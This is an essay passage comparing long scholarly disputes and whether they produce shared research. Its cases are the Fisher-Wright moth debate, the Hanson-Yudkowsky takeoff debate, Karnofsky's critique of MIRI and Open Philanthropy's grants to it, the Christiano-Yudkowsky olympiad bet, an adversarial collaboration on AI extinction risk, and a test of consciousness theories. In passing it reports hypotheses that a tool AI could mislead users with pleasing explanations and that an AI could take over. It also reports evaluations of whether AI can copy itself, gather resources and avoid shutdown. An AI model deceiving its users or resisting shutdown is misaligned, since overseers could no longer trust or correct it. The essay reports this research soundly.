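Conferences probably reinforce the habit. In Silva and Oduro's data, 55 percent of the papers focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5 percent of all the papers. A paper at one of those conferences was about 50 times more likely to focus on race than a paper elsewhere. Silva and Oduro also found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Even without any dislike between the camps, a referee used to such metrics may not know how to judge a set of interviews. An author who expects this will send the paper to an ethics conference, where few safety researchers will read it.

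Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, but they concede that it may be a main cause of the open confrontation. Ethics and safety research have largely separate funders, who can decide which students to support and which questions those students learn to ask. If older interpretability researchers renamed their work partly because of money, as Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest, a funder who paid for joint projects might get ethics and safety researchers to read each other's work even if the camps did not reconcile. But without data on who paid for each paper, we can't separate the effect of funding from that of training.

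Personal conflict may still matter in ways that papers don't record. Researchers who despise a rival usually leave the rival out of their papers rather than attack them, so some of the 95 percent may be silent out of hostility. Much of the arguing also takes place on social media and forums, which neither study covered. A student who saw the arguments of 2023 might have decided not to work with the other side, and neither data set would show that decision.

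A few famous people refusing to work together probably has little direct effect, though. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, a far more drastic change than any feud has caused, homophily rose by less than three percentage points. Detecting the slower effect on students would require comparing homophily before and after Google parted with Gebru in 2020, and before and after the pause letter of 2023. Roytburg and Miller combined all six years into one network, so their figures can't show whether the camps moved apart after either event.

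## Long arguments between opponents, and when they produce shared research

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly leave one another out of their papers. Opponents who argue directly for years at least have to read each other's work, and their argument can give other people a question to study. This depends less on whether the opponents like each other than on whether they disagree about something that somebody can measure within a few years.

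### Fisher, Wright and the scarlet tiger moth

Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright did much to create population genetics, and at first they helped each other. Fisher met Wright on a tour of the United States in 1924 and later sent him a paper on how populations lose inherited variation. Wright calculated that the loss is twice as fast as Fisher had thought, and their letters led Fisher to find his mistake, according to *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*.

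The loss comes from genetic drift, which is random change in a gene's frequency. Suppose 50 moths breed. Each has two copies of a gene, and half of the 100 copies are type A. If the next generation's 100 copies are a random draw from these, the frequency of A will typically move by about five percentage points, to perhaps 45 or 55 percent. The following generation starts from there, and eventually one type disappears. If 5,000 moths breed, the typical change is only half a percentage point.

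As a rule of thumb, selection rather than drift determines a gene's fate if the gene's advantage is larger than 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals. That threshold is 1 percent for 50 moths and 0.01 percent for 5,000.

Wright thought genetic drift could help evolution. Some genes work well together but badly apart, so selection tends to remove one before the other arrives. In a small, partly isolated group, both might become common by chance, and migration could then spread the combination. Fisher saw no need for this. He wrote to Wright in 1929 that the population size, N, should usually be that of the whole species on the planet, which would make drift negligible. Wright found that biologically unrealistic, as *The History of the Panmictic Population Concept and Its Legacy* recounts.

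The two men also quarrelled over why harmful mutations are usually recessive. They then stopped writing to each other in the 1930s, and from then on they argued in journals.

Fisher pursued the argument through fieldwork with E. B. Ford, an Oxford zoologist. They studied scarlet tiger moths in a marsh at Cothill, near Oxford, where some of the moths carry a gene called *medionigra*, which gives them fewer and smaller pale spots. Fisher and Ford estimated the size of the population by marking moths, releasing them and seeing how many they caught again. If a tenth of the second catch had marks, the first catch was about a tenth of the population. Over eight years, the gene's frequency changed more than they thought drift could explain. In *The Spread of a Gene in Natural Conditions in a Colony* (1947), they concluded that selection, varying from year to year, was responsible, and that this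 was fatal to Wright's theory.

Wright replied in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ecological Genetics* lists his objections:

- His theory had always combined drift with selection, mutation and migration, so showing that selection acts did not refute it.
- The result depended on a figure from a decade before the careful study, when nobody had estimated the population.
- Fisher and Ford had caught only some of the moths, and the resulting sampling error accounted for 55 percent of the variation they were trying to explain.
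- If selection explained everything, the gene would have had to swing from a 50 percent disadvantage to a 50 percent advantage, and they had named no change in the environment that was nearly so large.
- They had probably overestimated the breeding population, perhaps tenfold, because some moths leave far more offspring than others.

The last objection matters a good deal. If a gene has a frequency of 5 percent, drift typically changes that frequency by about half a percentage point a year when 1,000 moths breed, and by about one and a half points when only 100 do.

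In *The "Sewall Wright Effect"* (1950), Fisher and Ford complained that Wright had misstated their views. They said they had never claimed that selection did everything, only that large populations fluctuated too, so fluctuation gave small isolated ones no special advantage. They also quoted a 1931 paper in which Wright called drift in small groups apparently the only adequate basis for continuous evolution. They had a point, since Wright's later statements put less weight on drift. Wright had also cited certain rearranged chromosomes in fruit flies as neutral, but his own experiments with Theodosius Dobzhansky, published in 1946, showed that selection changed their frequency.

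By then the two sides were hardly trying to persuade each other, but others kept counting the moths. *Fluctuating selection*, a review of these studies, puts the gene's average disadvantage at about 10 percent over more than 60 years, with large differences between years. Nobody knows what causes the disadvantage. Later work also supported Wright on several points. The effective breeding population was less than half of what Fisher and Ford had assumed, and more careful studies cut Ford's estimates of the strength of selection by about two-thirds. The wing pattern also depends partly on temperature, so Ford may have misclassified some moths. Statisticians still use the data, and *Selection Estimation from Genetic Time-Series Data* tested a new method on 52 yearly counts from 1939 to 1999.

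Biologists have repeated the comparison in other species with better tools. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, a 2024 study of stick insects, used DNA to estimate an effective local population of 110, which avoids the guess Wright had complained about. The frequency of striped insects changed 1.3 to 2.7 times as much per generation as drift would predict. The result favors Fisher's side of the argument, since the study calculated that drift could explain the change only if the population were below 40.

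The argument also left things out. According to a passage quoted in Discover, drift was fairly minor in Wright's own view, and the row over it obscured a deeper disagreement about whether selection steadily raises a population's average fitness. Ford, who worked closely with Fisher, defined the variation worth studying in a way that nearly excluded drift. He looked only at conspicuous forms, such as spots and bands, and only where the rarest was too common for repeated mutation to explain. A new laboratory technique exposed this gap in the mid-1960s, after Fisher's death in 1962. It let biologists compare proteins whether or not they made a visible difference, and they found that 15 to 40 percent of genes varied within a species, far more than the kind of selection Ford studied could maintain. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most change at this level comes from drift.

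### Hanson and Yudkowsky on an intelligence explosion

AI alignment has also had several long arguments, mostly with much less ill feeling. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, and that one project could therefore overtake the rest of the world. Hanson also thought growth might speed up sharply. The world economy had gone from doubling about every thousand years under farming to about every 15 under industry, and he thought the next change might cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But he expected progress to come from many small innovations that firms copy from and sell to each other, and he expected many firms to share in the growth.

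Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were colleagues who disagreed, and they debated again in person in 2011. MIRI published their exchange as a book in 2013. The exchange defined a question that alignment researchers now call takeoff speed, which is how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research and how far ahead the leader will get.

Much of this depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose an AI system takes 12 months to double its research ability. If each further doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, any number of doublings will fit into five years. If each takes 25 percent longer, the first five will take more than eight years. In 2008, neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had data that could distinguish these cases, so Yudkowsky argued by analogy with the evolution of human intelligence, and Hanson with economic history.

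Other people turned parts of the argument into research. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of intellectual work to all of it. His central estimate was about three years. In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth examined whether progress in software alone could be self-reinforcing, and concluded that it plausibly could.

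Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has clearly won the argument in the years since. Several companies have models of similar ability and quickly copy each other's methods, as Hanson would have expected. But most of the progress came from one general method, training large neural networks. Hanson had expected many specialised parts, and thought that computer emulations of human brains might come first. The two also said little about how companies would train such systems or what governments might do. By 2026 AI was doing some of the research at the companies that build it, so they could finally measure its effect on the pace of progress. The employees who petitioned the US government in July 2026 were worried about this use of AI.

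### Karnofsky's critique and the money that followed

In 2010 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks but that the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013) was not a strong choice for donors. He said he was open to changing his mind (GiveWell 2010). Two years later he explained his view of the institute at length.

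The Singularity Institute wanted to work out mathematically what goals a superhuman AI should have, so that the first one would be safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that even if the institute produced such a design and a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world checked the proof, switching the system on would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way.

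Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides what to do. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the result. The two programs differ only in the last step, so he saw no reason why programmers couldn't leave that step out.

Yudkowsky thanked him for the criticism and disagreed with most of it. He argued that a tool that designs a molecule to cure a disease has to explain its plan to people who can't check it. If programmers instruct it to choose explanations that users will understand or like, it may satisfy the instruction with explanations that mislead them. Making a safe tool would therefore require much the same skills as making a safe agent. He also pointed out that plenty of software, such as stock-trading programs, acts without asking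 anyone.

The conflict was not personal. Karnofsky wrote that he did not intend to hurt the institute, and he showed a draft to its director, Luke Muehlhauser, who generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had no clear written answer. The institute changed its name the next year and concentrated on technical research. The criticism may have encouraged this, though the institute could have had other reasons.

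Karnofsky's own change of mind probably had more effect on the field. He had guessed that AI experts were unconcerned for good reasons, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. As he got to know the experts, he found that hardly anybody had studied the problem (Karnofsky 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*). He became an advocate of work on AI risk, which was a major reason Open Philanthropy, the foundation he led, began to fund it.

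In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed MIRI's papers, as did eight outside academics. They found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, comparable to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the work was good. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 despite "strong reservations", partly because so few people were qualified to judge the research and its own verdict might be wrong. MIRI (2016) announced that this was its largest grant up to then.

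The review also shows how few people the foundation could ask. Amodei had shared a house with Karnofsky earlier that year. Christiano, who was the most optimistic about MIRI's work, had collaborated with MIRI, so the foundation avoided older papers to limit the conflict of interest. The outside reviewers make it less likely that friendships decided the result.

Open Philanthropy also worried about MIRI's undiplomatic communication, which it believed had made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on the risks because they feared being associated with MIRI. If so, an ally's reputation can deter people from a subject much as a powerful opponent can. The foundation did not say how many researchers were affected.

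A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* attributes the increase largely to one very favourable review, by an outstanding machine-learning researcher, of a result on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy's other advisers remained sceptical on balance. It added about $2.65 million in 2019, when it saw the arguments for and against much as before. A further $7.7 million in 2020 brought its general grants to MIRI to about $14.6 million. Karnofsky's doubts limited the first grant, but they did not become a grudge that blocked funding for MIRI's line of research.

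The question of tools and agents has lasted too. A chatbot that only answers questions is close to Karnofsky's tool, and a company can turn the same model into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its instructions. Karnofsky was right that carrying out instructions is a separable step, but companies have eagerly added it because customers will pay for an AI that does the work. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, which revives the idea for much more capable systems. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thought a leading company could reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might adopt.

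### Yudkowsky's discussions with Ngo and Christiano

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, asked why an AI good enough to help solve alignment would have to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the ability to find plans that work in the real world is itself dangerous, whatever the plans are for. Ngo thought AI systems might do useful research before they had large goals of their own, and he wanted evidence for a claim about intelligence as general as Yudkowsky's.

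Christiano took up Hanson's side of the older argument, with neural networks in mind. He expected that before any AI could transform the world, a slightly worse one would already have had large economic effects. He had suggested testing this by whether the world economy doubled over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected little warning of that kind.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were often frustrated with each other, but they weren't enemies. They had trouble finding something to bet on because they expected similar things for most of the next few years. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached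 that standard by solving five of the six problems.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though the result is weak evidence about whether a takeoff would be sudden. He had given the event about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had found the two men equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. Christiano had described the same update in advance, saying that a win would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. Settling a disagreement this way would take many such bets, and they had found only one good one.

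The conversations helped others see where the disagreements were. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect disaster, and Christiano answered with a list of where he agreed and disagreed. The same year Ngo and two colleagues restated the main worries in the language of deep learning, so that machine-learning researchers could criticise them without first reading years of blog posts. Christiano's organisation began testing whether language models could copy themselves and acquire resources, a project that later became the independent group METR. The conversations can't be credited with that project, since Christiano had his own reasons for wanting such tests. Bias, labour and the other subjects of AI ethics hardly came up.

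In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had not adopted Christiano's more hopeful view in the four years since their discussions. Most alignment researchers still held positions between the two.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more organised approach called adversarial collaboration. Ideally, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand what result would count against each of them. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, present the method as a remedy for the many unresolved scientific disputes.

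In a 2022 tournament run by the institute, AI experts thought human extinction from AI was much more likely than "superforecasters" did. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, usually about politics over a year or two. The two groups may not have talked for long enough, so in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants.

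*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project that brought together people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky, who had become one of the best-known advocates of the view he once doubted. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and they summarised each other's opinions. Moderators stepped in a few times when the online discussion became combative. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

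| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, eight weeks later | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
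| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

(An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for a million years.)

The groups barely moved closer, and the arguments explain only part of that small shift. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

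Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas. A crux's usefulness depends on both how likely the event is and how far it would move someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person who puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event. The person's estimate drops to 6.2 percent if the event happens, but there is an 80 percent chance that it doesn't, in which case the estimate rises by less than five points, to 29.7 percent.

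One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics wanted to see a real demonstration of danger, while the worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one.

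Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one group. The worried participants mainly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics mainly wanted to know whether AI would seek power or whether new lethal technologies would appear. General progress in what AI can do was not a strong crux for either group. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected AI's first olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030, and both forecasts were years too late. By the participants' own account, though, such a surprise need not change anyone's estimate of extinction risk much.

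The two groups reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the fact that humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. Both groups also said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. That could be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind probably reflects new evidence, but it also resembles the distrust model, in which people learn mostly from those who already agree with them.

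The project involved only 22 people, whom the organisers had chosen partly for being collaborative, so it can't show how typical such stubbornness is. It did narrow a vague dispute about whether AI is dangerous to one about timing and how society will respond. In December 2025 the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The article's subtitle refers only to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the 2024 report's referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

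### A test of two theories of consciousness

Consciousness research is also a young field, but opposing researchers in it disagreed about something they could measure straight away. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the brain.

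Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with a group of neutral researchers to agree on predictions and on what would count as failure. They set these out in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data so that neither side could steer the outcome. They showed faces, objects and letters to 256 people for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

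Each theory passed some tests and failed others. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Activity in the prefrontal cortex also indicated whether people were seeing a face or an object, but not which face or object. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they did not.

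The dispute had meanwhile become hostile. The teams presented early results in June 2023, and 124 researchers, some of them supporters of rival theories, signed an open letter that September calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory, and said the experiments had not tested the theory's core claims. Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, and his colleagues rejected the label and replied in 2025 that it came from a clash between two approaches to consciousness.

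The complaint that the experiments did not test the theory's core was partly justified, and it applies to the rival theory too. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where and when activity should occur in the brain because the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test directly. A theorist can therefore accept the result, change the brain region and keep the theory. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner and let each side publish its own interpretation alongside theirs.

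The two sides had planned the experiment years before the hostile letter, so the letter can't have inspired it, and it didn't stop them from finishing it. Working together gave them a large set of data and two failed predictions that neither side could easily blame on the other's methods. Unlike the signatories of the hurricane assessment, these opponents produced new evidence but did not agree on what it meant.

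*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, written in October 2026, argues that the more important lesson was about the measurements rather than the theories. Some of the same people have continued to test both theories in animals. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out experiments on mice and non-human primates. Researchers can record single neurons much more freely in these animals than in people. The co-authors include Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory.
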